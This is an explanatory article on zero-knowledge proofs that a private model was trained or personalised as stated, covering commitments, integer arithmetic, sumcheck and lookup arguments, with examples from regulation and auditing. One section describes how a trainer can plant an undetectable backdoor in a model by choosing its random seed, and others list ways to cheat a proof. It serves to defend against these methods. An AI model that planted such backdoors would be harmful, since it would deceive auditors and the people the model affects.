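# Proving how a private model was trained or personalised without revealing its data or weights

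## What is a proof of training, and who would ask for one?

A proof of training is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a private machine-learning model was produced by running a stated training procedure on a fixed dataset. The trainer (or prover), who holds the model and the data, produces the evidence, and a verifier checks it without seeing either. A proof of personalisation is the same kind of evidence for a shared base model that someone has adapted to their own private data. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined the idea and introduced the abbreviation zkPoT, for zero-knowledge proof of training.

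In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, partly over how it had built the models that help decide who gets a loan and at what price. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations. The settlement, set out in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, requires the company to keep an inventory of the algorithms that trained each model, the data that went in and the parameters in use. Earnest must also give the office raw data on Massachusetts consumers on reasonable request.

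An inventory is only a description, though. A regulator who reads that a certain algorithm and dataset produced a certain model cannot tell whether the lender now uses that model to score applicants. She could check by repeating the training if she had all the data, the settings and the weights to compare. But suppose the model is a trade secret and the loan files may not leave the lender, because they hold the incomes and repayment histories of people who never agreed to their release. She still needs to know how the lender trained the model.

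When models are personalised on phones, it is the company that wants proof. A firm ships a base model for a keyboard, photo sorter or voice assistant, and each phone adapts its copy to its owner's private data. The adapted weights then carry sensitive information about the owner, who has good reason not to send them back. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) consider a company that later has to remove the influence of certain training examples from every copy, for instance after a deletion request under privacy law. Some owners may ignore the instruction or falsely report that they followed it, so the company wants evidence about weights it will never see. Maheri and colleagues prove only the deletion step, because they judge proofs of full training too demanding for such devices.

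### What happens during training

A model is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from some initial weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the program takes a small batch of records, compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. For logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, Garg and colleagues write the step as

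new w = w − (a / B) · Xᵀ ( f(Xw) − y )

where w is the list of weights, X the batch of B records, y their true outcomes, f the function that turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and a the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a toy credit model has a single weight, 0.2, and trains on a batch of two borrowers. One has debts a unit above average and defaulted (outcome 1); the other has debts a unit below average and repaid (outcome 0). Garg and colleagues use a simplified f that adds one half to the score and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3. Both predictions are off by 0.3, and a larger weight would reduce both errors. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.23. Training then repeats these steps with the next batch. A neural network is trained in the same loop, with far more weights and a longer formula.

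Training on the same data with the batches in a different order generally produces different final weights, so the statement "we trained on this dataset" is incomplete until the order is fixed too. A program draws the order from a random seed, a starting number that determines all the "random" choices after it. A trainer who is free to try many seeds has some choice over the result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) takes the order from a public source of random bits, after the trainer has fixed the data. Even then, two honest runs may produce slightly different weights. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives different results on different hardware and compilers, which is one reason cryptographic proofs use scaled integers instead.

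Nobody can tell from the finished weights how a model was trained. According to Melissaris and colleagues, a dishonest provider could today ship a hand-crafted model, mix in unauthorised data, or skip part of the training, all without the client noticing.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The trainer first has to commit to one particular model and one particular dataset. A commitment is a short string that the trainer computes from the hidden data and hands over or publishes in its place. It must be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the trainer cannot later produce different data that matches it (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A lender that publishes one commitment to its loan files and another to its model reveals nothing about any borrower to the regulator,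 but cannot later swap the files or the model.

The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scientific American's *Where's Waldo?* illustrates this with a woman who tells a friend that she can distinguish two green balls that look identical to him. He mixes them behind his back, shows her one and asks which it is, and they repeat this as often as he likes.

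If she can see the difference, she passes every round. This property, completeness, means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. If she is bluffing, she has a one in two chance of passing a single round and a less than one in a billion chance of passing thirty. Soundness means that a cheating prover fails, except with a probability that the verifier can make as small as he wants. The test is also zero knowledge, because he learns that she can tell the balls apart, but not how she does it or which ball is greener. He can't even persuade a third person with a film of the test, since the two of them might have staged it.

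In a proof of training, the data, the weights and all the intermediate results form the witness, the secret values that make the statement true. Soundness means that the proof must fail if the trainer cheats. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on proofs for adapted language models, lists several ways to cheat: swapping in a sample that the rules exclude, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the training settings. Many of these proofs need no rounds of questions, because the trainer produces a single file that any number of verifiers can check.

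Cryptographers usually require the prover to know the witness, which is slightly stronger than requiring the statement to be true. Balan and colleagues explain the difference with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits. There are more 257-bit inputs than 256-bit outputs, so two inputs must share an output, and anyone can prove that such a pair exists without being able to name one. For a proof of training, the regulator needs to know that the lender actually holds a dataset that would have produced the model, because knowing only that one exists is no use.

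### The exact claim

Garg and colleagues put the central claim in three parts. The prover holds a model that matches one commitment; the prover holds a dataset that matches another; and the prover trained that model on that dataset according to a stated algorithm. Melissaris and colleagues write the same conditions in symbols:

C_M = Com(M; r),  C_D = Com(D; ρ),  M = Train(D)

The verifier sees the two commitments, C_M and C_D, and the training algorithm, Train. The prover keeps the model M, the dataset D and the random values r and ρ used to make the commitments secret. The description of Train has to be quite detailed, so some information about the model is revealed. Garg and colleagues include the number of steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size. The protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also reveals the architecture, though it hides the weights.

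Melissaris and colleagues, some of them at JPMorgan, have built such a proof for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and that financial firms use widely. One of their three test datasets records credit defaults, so the lender's case is plausible.

The proof does not by itself show that a credit model is fair. It is useful because other proofs can attach to the same two commitments. The lender could also prove that the committed dataset has some property the regulator cares about, or that a particular applicant's answer came from the committed model. However, the lender could still forge the dataset or choose it freely before committing to it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, a 2026 paper on certifying finished models, excludes this case from its threat model and notes that its assumption matches earlier work on proofs of training.

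### Who distrusts whom

Authors mention audits more than any other use. The verifier may be a regulator, a customer, or a rightsholder who suspects that a company trained on copyrighted work. Policharla (2024), a co-author of Garg's paper, explains in a summary under the same title why an auditor would care about the training and not just the list of inputs. American law limits the factors that insurers may use to set health premiums, but leaving the forbidden factors out of the data is not enough, because permitted ones such as age and location can stand in for gender and race. The verifier in an audit worries that the trainer broke a rule, while the trainer has trade secrets and customer records to protect.

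In an ownership dispute, a company accused of stealing a model, or of distilling it (training a copy on another model's answers), could use a proof of training to show that it had trained the model itself. Garg and colleagues observe that publishing the weights to win such a dispute would be self-defeating, since the company would want to keep such a valuable model secret.

Outsourced training raises a more ordinary commercial dispute. A customer pays a contractor to train a model with certain data and settings, and the contractor can save money by secretly doing less. Scientific publishing has a similar problem. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) starts from readers who cannot afford to repeat a training run and so have to trust the researchers' account of what data went into it. Liu and Sharma think the trainer should bear the burden of proof.

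On phones and other personal devices, an individual wants privacy and a company wants proof. When the parties are states, each doubts the other. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers how countries might verify compliance with a future agreement on advanced AI. Disarmament research offers a loose precedent, a proposed zero-knowledge method for confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without showing inspectors its design.

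### Why not just show the data?

The most direct alternative is to hand over the data, the random seed and the final weights, and let the verifier repeat the training. This reveals everything the trainer wanted to protect. Garg and colleagues note that a proof that exposes the dataset defeats its own purpose when the claim is that the training method protected people's privacy. The verifier must also do as much computing as the trainer did.

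European law nevertheless relies on disclosure. The EU's AI Act counts credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains, and the duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page gives market surveillance authorities full access to training, validation and testing data where their task requires it. They can also see source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, which must keep what it learns confidential. This arrangement is reasonable for a supervisor with legal powers and staff, but it does not help the rejected applicant, the business customer or a foreign government.

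A neutral third party could inspect the files instead, but Policharla doubts that companies would give even an auditor unrestricted access, and adds that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that auditing takes rare expertise and strong security, and that often no auditor exists whom both sides trust. They also consider multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own data hidden, but versions that withstand cheating participants need enormous amounts of communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimate that training a small eight-layer image network this way could take 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees.

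Most verifiers now have to rely on the trainer's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 review of verification methods, says that developers' self-reported evaluation results are easy to obtain but provide "very little confidence" on their own. Many rules for the largest models apply above a threshold of training compute, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) says that their enforcement also relies on self-reporting.

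### Four families of protocol

Researchers have developed four ways to supply better evidence. In a cryptographic proof of training, the trainer proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights follow from the committed data under the stated algorithm. An outcome certificate proves a property of the finished model rather than the steps that produced it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, proves the score that a hidden language model attains on public text. In the re-running family, the trainer keeps a record of the run and a checker repeats a random sample of its steps. Liu and Sharma tested this approach on language models of up to 2 billion parameters. Hardware attestation relies on a chip that signs a statement about the program it ran. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a company could use such chips to show that a training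 run met agreed limits without revealing the exact figures.

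## How can someone commit to a private model and private data?

A lender must publish commitments to its credit model and loan files before it can prove anything about them. The simplest commitment is a hash of the data, but proofs of training usually need a more elaborate kind, because the verifier has to check calculations on numbers she never sees.

### Turning weights and records into integers

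Cryptographic proofs do arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a very large prime, q. The trainer therefore converts every weight and every entry in the dataset into such a number first. Garg and colleagues keep m binary digits after the point and store a real number a as

Rep(a) = a · 2^m mod q

Results below q/2 stand for positive numbers and results above q/2 for negative ones. In the toy credit model, one training step raised the weight to 0.23. With a scale of 1,000 instead of a power of two, the trainer would store 0.23 as 230 and −0.23 as q − 230. These add up to q, which counts as zero, so addition works correctly. Multiplication needs an extra rounding step, which the trainer must also prove was done correctly.

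The model is now a long table of integers, and so is the dataset.

### Hashes, salts and trees

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns the whole table into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output, which makes the hash binding.

A plain hash does not hide the model, though. Suppose the regulator guesses that the toy model's weight lies between −5 and 5. At a scale of 1,000 there are only 10,001 possibilities, so she can hash them all and see which one matches. Similarly, someone who knows a borrower's income and debts could test whether the loan record is marked "defaulted". To prevent this, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have the trainer hash the weights together with a salt, a long random number that the trainer keeps secret, so that a snooper would have to guess the salt as well.

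A single hash of the whole dataset is also inconvenient, because to show the verifier one record, the trainer would have to hand over all the others so the hash could be recomputed. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer hashes each record with its own salt, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To open one record, the trainer reveals that record, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier recomputes the path upwards and compares the result with the root. Garg and colleagues tested their protocol on 262,144 (2^18) records. Opening one record in a Merkle tree of that size would take only 18 neighbouring hashes.

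The trainer can keep the record hidden and prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid path. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses this to show that every example in a training batch belongs to the committed dataset, without revealing which ones. Its trainer also publishes a manifest that ties the data sources, the preprocessing code and the rules for which data is eligible to the same commitment.

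### Polynomial commitments

A Merkle tree works well for looking up one record, but a proof of training concerns all the weights and records, and opening every entry would reveal them. A polynomial commitment instead lets the verifier ask for a single number that depends on every entry.

Take a table with only two weights, 3 and 5. The trainer treats them as two points on a line:

T(X) = 3(1 − X) + 5X

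The line gives 3 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1. The verifier can ask for its value at any other point, say X = 10, where it is 23. If the trainer had swapped the 5 for a 6, the value would be 33. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random point from a huge range will almost certainly expose the swap.

The trainer represents a table of 2^n entries as a polynomial in n variables. The polynomials for two different tables agree at a random point with a probability of at most n/q. In *zkLLMPoT*, q is about 2^255, and a table of a billion weights needs 30 variables, so the chance of missing a difference is negligible. Many proof systems reduce a long calculation on hidden numbers to finding the value of such a polynomial at a random point. They need a polynomial commitment so that the verifier can trust that value.

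The trainer must commit before anyone picks the point. A trainer who knew the point would be X = 10 could commit to the weights 13 and 14 instead, because their line also has the value 23 there. If no verifier is there to pick the point, the trainer computes it from a hash of the commitment, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

The trainer must also show that the answer really comes from the committed table. For this, *zkLLMPoT* arranges the table in rows and uses a type of commitment that Torben Pedersen published in 1991. For a row with the weights m₁, m₂ and so on, the commitment is

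C = m₁·g₁ + m₂·g₂ + … + ρ·h

where g₁, g₂, … and h are public elements of a mathematical group and ρ is a random number that the trainer keeps secret. A trainer who could find other weights with the same C could also solve the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible at this size.

The last term acts as a salt. Without it, an auditor could confirm a guess about a row's contents, which is a real danger because rounded weights take relatively few values. The term makes C completely random whatever the row contains, so even unlimited computing power would reveal nothing about the row. Binding is weaker because it holds only while discrete logarithms remain hard to compute.

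Pedersen commitments are also additive, so the sum of the commitments to two rows is a commitment to the sum of the rows. The verifier can therefore combine all the row commitments herself, using multipliers that depend only on the chosen point. The trainer then proves that the combined row gives the claimed value, without sending the row. A billion weights in a square layout would need about 33,000 row commitments.

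Garg and colleagues avoid these group operations by building their polynomial commitments from hash functions, which are faster. They save more time by accepting a slightly looser form of binding, in which the trainer commits to a short list of possible polynomials rather than exactly one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues mainly use a scheme with shorter proofs, but it needs a public string computed from a secret number that must remain unknown to everyone. When they wrote, more than 75 participants had contributed to the existing string, which is safe if at least one of them was honest.

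On a single A100 graphics processor, *zkLLMPoT* took 138 to 206 seconds to commit to models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, longer than the 41 to 59 seconds it took to prove the main operations of an evaluation. But the trainer commits only once per model and can reuse the commitment in every later audit.

### The formal definition

Garg and colleagues describe training as a public algorithm C that takes the data and some random choices and returns a model:

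model = C(data, rand)

A zero-knowledge proof of training then consists of three procedures:

σ = Commit(data, rand)

(model, σ′, π) = Prove(data, rand)

b = Verify(σ, σ′, π)

Here σ is a commitment to the data and the random choices, σ′ is a commitment to the model, and π is the proof. Verify returns 1 if the verifier should accept and 0 otherwise. The procedures must meet three conditions.

**Correctness.** If the trainer is honest, the verifier always accepts:

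Pr[ Verify(σ, σ′, π) = 1 ] = 1

**Soundness.** Suppose a cheating trainer with realistic computing power knows the data and the random choices and produces a different model, model\*, with a commitment σ\* and a proof π\*. Then

Pr[ Verify(σ, σ\*, π\*) = 1 and model\* ≠ model ] = negl(λ)

The number λ sets the security level, and negl(λ) is a probability that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. Verify never receives the model, so σ\* has to be read as a commitment to model\*. Since the algorithm, the data and the random choices are fixed, only one model is correct, and the trainer cannot pass off another model as correct.

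**Zero knowledge.** There is a simulator, Sim, that has seen neither the data nor the model, yet its output is indistinguishable from a real set of commitments and a real proof:

Sim(1^λ) ≈ (σ, σ′, π)

This is the idea behind the staged film of the green balls. If someone who has never seen the loan files can produce something that looks just like the lender's proof, then the proof cannot contain information about the files. A dishonest trainer can't use the simulator to cheat, because it works by choosing the verifier's random questions in advance, which the trainer can't do.

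Garg and colleagues also limit the proof's size and the work needed to produce and check it. If training takes time T, the proof's size must grow more slowly than T, and the prover's work may grow no faster than T log T. The verifier's work may grow in proportion to T, so their definition does not guarantee that checking takes much less work than training.

The definition also assumes that the trainer made the first commitment honestly. Melissaris and colleagues are stricter and require the prover to know a dataset and a model that fit the commitments. They leave out the random choices because their version of XGBoost training takes only the dataset as input. Neither definition guarantees that the committed data are authentic.

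### Why the trainer should not choose the randomness

Committing to the random choices stops the trainer from changing them later, but the trainer could still have picked convenient ones at the start. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for one family of learning algorithms, a trainer can plant a backdoor just by controlling the random choices, while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets someone who knows about it change the model's answers on chosen inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the data and the random choices. The model would still pass a proof of training, because the trainer did run C on the committed inputs.

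Garg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could generate the random choices herself. When no public source of random bits is available, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the root of the Merkle tree over the committed data, and hash it repeatedly if they need more bits. This is convenient but gives the trainer some ability to cheat, because the trainer can change one salt to get a new root, and repeat this until the training order looks favourable.

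Public randomness can also leak information, because a verifier who knows the seed can work out which numbered records went into each batch, though not what they contain. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore offers a private mode that also hides the record numbers.

### What to fix before training, and what after

The trainer should commit to the data before anyone draws the random bits. Otherwise the trainer could arrange for particular records to come first or last. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also sort the commitments to the individual records, which gives the trainer less control over the starting order.

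The architecture and settings must also be fixed, because they are part of C, and so must the initial weights. If the initial weights were not fixed, a trainer could take a model already trained on forbidden records, run one honest training step on permitted records, and obtain a valid proof for that step. Garg and colleagues make the initial weights public. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues start from random weights or a public pre-trained model, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has the trainer commit to the initial weights in advance.

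Many training methods also keep running averages of earlier updates, known as the optimiser state, and these affect every later step. Liu and Sharma list swapping this state between updates as one way to slip in an invalid step. Their training log therefore includes commitments to the weights and the optimiser state before and after each update, and to the batch.

The trainer can commit to the final weights only after training, but need not decide in advance when to stop. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system in which the trainer commits to the new weights after every step and attaches a proof that covers all the training so far. This flexibility also lets the trainer choose the stopping point that suits them best.

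Outcome certificates need a different order of steps. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses what to measure, the trainer commits to the finished weights, and then the auditor reveals the test text. If the auditor revealed the text earlier, the trainer could tune the model to it.

### A commitment alone proves very little

A lender can commit to anything, including random numbers, a stolen model or weights edited by hand, and the verifier would see no difference. The lender might not even know what its commitment contains, because it could have copied one that a competitor published. Melissaris and colleagues therefore begin with a proof that the trainer knows the contents of every commitment. They also check that every outcome in the committed dataset is a 0 or a 1, because a commitment doesn't guarantee that the data make sense.

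Showing how the contents of two commitments are related requires a separate proof. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) consider a trusted provider who commits to a base model and an untrusted company that commits to an adapted version. The company then proves that the difference between the two models follows an agreed rule, for example that no more than a certain number of weights changed. This connects the adapted model to the base model, but it does not show what data the company used or, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge, that the adapted model is safe.

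### Linking later proofs to the same model

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proofs of how a model was trained, how well it scored on a test, and whether it produced a particular answer. To confirm that a training proof and a later test concern the same weights, the regulator only has to check that the same commitment string, σ′, appears in both.

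Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use this kind of commitment in their audits. After the trainer has published the training proof, a user sends an audit function, such as a search for copyrighted works in the data. The trainer runs it on the hidden data and weights and proves that the result is correct. In this second proof, the trainer also hashes the weights again and shows that the hash matches the one in the training proof. Without this check, the trainer could run the audit on substitute weights that would give a better result.

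Sometimes nobody knows in advance that an audit will be necessary. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) consider organisations such as banks that train a model together without showing each other their data. A customer receives each prediction with a short cryptographic receipt that ties it to the model and the training data. If she asks for an audit much later, she can use the receipt to check that the banks have supplied the original data and model. Because she keeps the receipt, the banks do not have to store extra information about every prediction. Lycklama and colleagues report that their consistency check is up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on hashes or on commitments that can be added together.

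A proof can link commitments to a model's weights before and after an update. In the phone example of Maheri and colleagues, the owner commits to the personalised weights and proves that a new set of weights follows from them by the company's deletion rule. The company can then use the commitment to the new weights as the starting point for the next update. The deletion proof alone does not show how the owner obtained the personalised weights from the company's base model.

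### What the verifier still learns

The zero-knowledge condition does not cover anything in the public description of C, such as the architecture. Melissaris and colleagues publish the number of records, the number of features, the number and depth of the trees, the learning rate and several other settings. A competitor would therefore learn how many loan files the lender used and how many facts it holds about each borrower.

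The form of the commitments and proofs can also reveal the number of records or training steps. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues publish a separate commitment for each record, so anyone can count the records, whereas a Merkle root has the same length regardless of the number of records. A trainer who publishes one proof per step reveals the number of steps, but a Kaizen proof is 1.36 megabytes however many steps it covers.

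Even the shape of a model can reveal information about its data. XGBoost removes branches that do not improve its predictions, so the branches that remain depend on the loan files. Melissaris and colleagues hide the shape by filling the gaps with dummy branches, which send every record the same way. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that the dummies appear exactly where XGBoost would have removed a branch.

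Finally, every audit reveals its own result. If the audit function returned one of the weights, a valid proof would reveal that weight. Lycklama and colleagues allow only functions from an agreed list, applied to predictions that the system actually made, and they advise choosing the listed functions carefully.

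## How is a single training step proved without revealing it?

After committing to the data and to the weights before and after an update, the trainer must prove that the stated formula produces the new weights from the old ones. A model with one weight and one record is enough to show which part of this is difficult.

### One update by hand

The model predicts wx, and its loss, the measure of how wrong it is, is ½(wx − y)². Suppose w = 2, x = 3 and y = 9, with a learning rate of 0.1. The prediction is 2 × 3 = 6, so the error is 6 − 9 = −3. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss as w changes, is the error times x, or −9. The new weight is therefore

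2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9

and the model now predicts 8.7, which is closer to 9.

To prove this step, the trainer repeats it in whole numbers. At a scale of 100, the numbers 2, 3 and 9 become 200, 300 and 900, and the learning rate becomes 10. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the trainer has to drop the last two digits of each product, which is called truncation.

| Quantity | Calculation | After truncation |
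|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 200 × 300 = 60,000 | 600 |
| Error | 600 − 900 = −300 | not needed |
| Gradient | −300 × 300 = −90,000 | −900 |
| Change | 10 × (−900) = −9,000 | −90 |
| New weight | 200 − (−90) = 290 | not needed |

The result, 290, stands for 2.9. Truncation lost nothing here because the dropped digits were all zeros. With w = 2.01 and x = 3.03, the product would be 60,903 and truncation would leave 609, so the model would predict 6.09 instead of 6.0903. Such differences feed into every later step, and an integer run generally ends with slightly different weights from an ordinary one. The trainer therefore has to use the integer version of the algorithm from the start, rather than train a model in the usual way and prove it afterwards. Garg and colleagues consider this change standard in privacy-preserving machine learning and cite earlier work in which it had little effect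 on accuracy.

Every number in the table belongs to the witness, except the learning rate, which is public. The trainer proves that the hidden numbers satisfy the equations.

### Why the proof uses a finite field

The whole numbers modulo a prime q form a finite field, where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without rounding. Proof systems need this exactness to be sound. They turn the equations into polynomials, and a trainer who cheats ends up with a polynomial that should be zero everywhere but isn't. The verifier checks for this at a random point, as with the commitments. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros, so the verifier misses the cheating with probability at most d/q. For degree 2 and a q of about 2^128, this is about 1 in 2^127.

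With rounded decimals, the verifier would have to accept small discrepancies, and the argument would fail. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a nonzero polynomial can be very small at a random point, and that a cheating prover could shrink its error a little in every round. They construct a proof system that overcomes these problems, in which the verifier always accepts an honest result within a certain distance of the exact answer and very probably rejects any result beyond a larger distance. This is a theoretical advance, and the training proofs described below all use exact field arithmetic.

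Exact arithmetic takes a lot of computation on today's hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built to multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Each multiplication of that size takes many smaller ones.

### Why truncation and ReLU cost more than multiplication

In a finite field, a multiplication is a single equation, c = a · b. Truncation is harder to express because division in a field doesn't round. Modulo 7, for example, half of 1 is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1.

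The trainer therefore supplies the quotient and the remainder as extra secret numbers. To truncate 60,903, it commits to 609 and 3 and proves that

60,903 = 100 × 609 + 3

This equation is not enough, because 60,903 also equals 100 × 700 − 9,097, so a cheating trainer could claim that the answer was 700. The trainer must also prove that the remainder is between 0 and 99 and that the quotient is of a plausible size.

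Garg and colleagues prove that a number lies in such a range by writing it in binary. The trainer commits to every bit b and proves that b² − b = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. It then proves that the bits, each multiplied by its power of two, add up to the number. Binary is one reason real systems use a scale such as 2^16 instead of 100. At that scale the remainder alone takes 16 committed bits, so truncating a product takes many more equations than computing it.

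Neural networks also apply a simple function between layers, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A finite field doesn't distinguish negative numbers from positive ones, since −1 is the same element as q − 1. ReLU also has no short formula, because it is zero on about half the field, and a polynomial with that many zeros must have a degree of at least about q/2, which is enormous. The trainer therefore has to commit to the number's bits again and read the sign from them. Some early systems squared the number instead, which takes only one multiplication but gives a different kind of network.

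### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 6.9 × 10^10, but checking a claimed answer takes much less computation.

To check a claim that AB = C, where all three are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. She multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3 × 4,096², or about 5 × 10^7, multiplications. This is less than a thousandth of the work of multiplying A by B.

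For a small example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4],  B = [5 6; 7 8],  AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A cheat replaces the 50 with 51. With r = (1, 10), the verifier computes Br = (65, 87) and A(Br) = (239, 543). The false C gives (239, 553), so she rejects it. If C is wrong anywhere, a random r from the field fails to expose it with a probability of at most 1/q.

This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, requires the verifier to read all three matrices. In a proof of training, that would reveal the private data and weights they contain.

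### Sumcheck

Sumcheck lets the verifier check the product without reading the matrices. As with the commitments described earlier, the trainer represents each matrix as a polynomial, which agrees with the matrix at the original positions and also has values in between. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 12 variables give the row number in binary and 12 give the column number. The verifier picks a random row point u and a random column point v, and the trainer has to prove that

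C(u, v) = Σ A(u, j) · B(j, v)

where j runs over the 4,096 columns of A. Choosing u and v amounts to mixing all the rows of A into one list and all the columns of B into another. The question is now whether the products of two hidden lists add up to a given number.

Take two lists of only four numbers, a = (1, 2, 3, 4) and b = (2, 1, 0, 1). The trainer claims that

1×2 + 2×1 + 3×0 + 4×1 = 8

In the first round, the trainer draws a line from each number in the first half of a list to the matching number in the second half. For a, the lines are 1 + 2X and 2 + 2X. For b, they are 2 − 2X and 1. The trainer multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the verifier the polynomial

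g(X) = (1 + 2X)(2 − 2X) + (2 + 2X) · 1 = 4 + 4X − 4X²

g(0) and g(1) are the sums for the first and second halves of the lists, so the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 4 = 8. She then picks a random point, say X = 3, where g is −20. At X = 3 the lines give two shorter lists, (7, 8) and (−4, 1), and the trainer has to prove that the products of their matching entries add up to −20.

In the second round, the trainer sends

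h(Y) = (7 + Y)(−4 + 5Y) = −28 + 31Y + 5Y²

The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −28 + 8 = −20 and picks another point, say Y = 2, where h is 54. This reduces each list to one number, 9 for a and 6 for b. The trainer uses the polynomial commitments to prove that these two values are correct, and the verifier checks that 9 × 6 = 54.

If the trainer had claimed 9 at the start, it would have had to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. At a random point, that polynomial would almost certainly give a wrong value, leaving the trainer with another false claim to prove in the next round. In the last round, the false claim would fail the check against the committed values.

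Each round halves the lists, so lists of 4,096 numbers take 12 rounds. In each round the trainer sends one quadratic, which has three coefficients, so the verifier receives 36 numbers plus the proofs that open the commitments. The trainer has to multiply the matrices anyway to train the model, so the extra arithmetic for sumcheck is mostly the mixing of rows and columns, again about 5 × 10^7 multiplications. The commitments require further computation, and Xia and colleagues note that they can become the slowest part once a graphics processor has sped up the sumcheck.

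The polynomials g and h depend on the hidden lists, so this plain version of sumcheck leaks information. Garg and colleagues use a related one-variable version and add a mask. The trainer commits to a random polynomial and states its sum. The verifier then picks a random number c, and the trainer runs sumcheck on c times the real polynomial plus the random one. The verifier knows the expected total, but the random polynomial hides the real one in every message.

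The same method works for a whole network. In *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing*, Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2023) describe a chain of "promises". The trainer starts with a claim about the network's output, and each layer's proof replaces a claim about that layer's output with one about its input. At the end, the verifier only has to check a claim about the data and the weights, which she can compare with the commitments. Peng and colleagues say many proofs for neural networks use sumcheck because it suits layered computations in this way.

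### Lookup tables for everything else

Language models use functions that are even harder to handle in a proof than ReLU, such as exponentials and square roots. The trainer can show that each input and its output appear together in a public table of correct values, instead of proving the calculation itself.

A table for ReLU on the whole numbers from −2 to 2 has five rows: (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the trainer used ReLU three times, with the secret pairs (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (−1, 0). It must show that every pair is in the table without revealing which rows it used. First, the verifier supplies a random number, say 10, and each pair becomes a single number, the input plus 10 times the output. The trainer's pairs become −1, 22 and −1.

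The trainer also commits to how often it used each row. The verifier then picks another random number, β, and the trainer proves that two sums are equal. In the notation of *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for fine-tuning language models, the equation is

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

where the sᵢ are the trainer's secret numbers, the tⱼ are the rows of the table and mⱼ is the number of times that the trainer used row j. In this example, both sides are 2/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22). If the trainer had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the left side would contain 1/(β + 9). No row of the table produces such a term, so the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random β.

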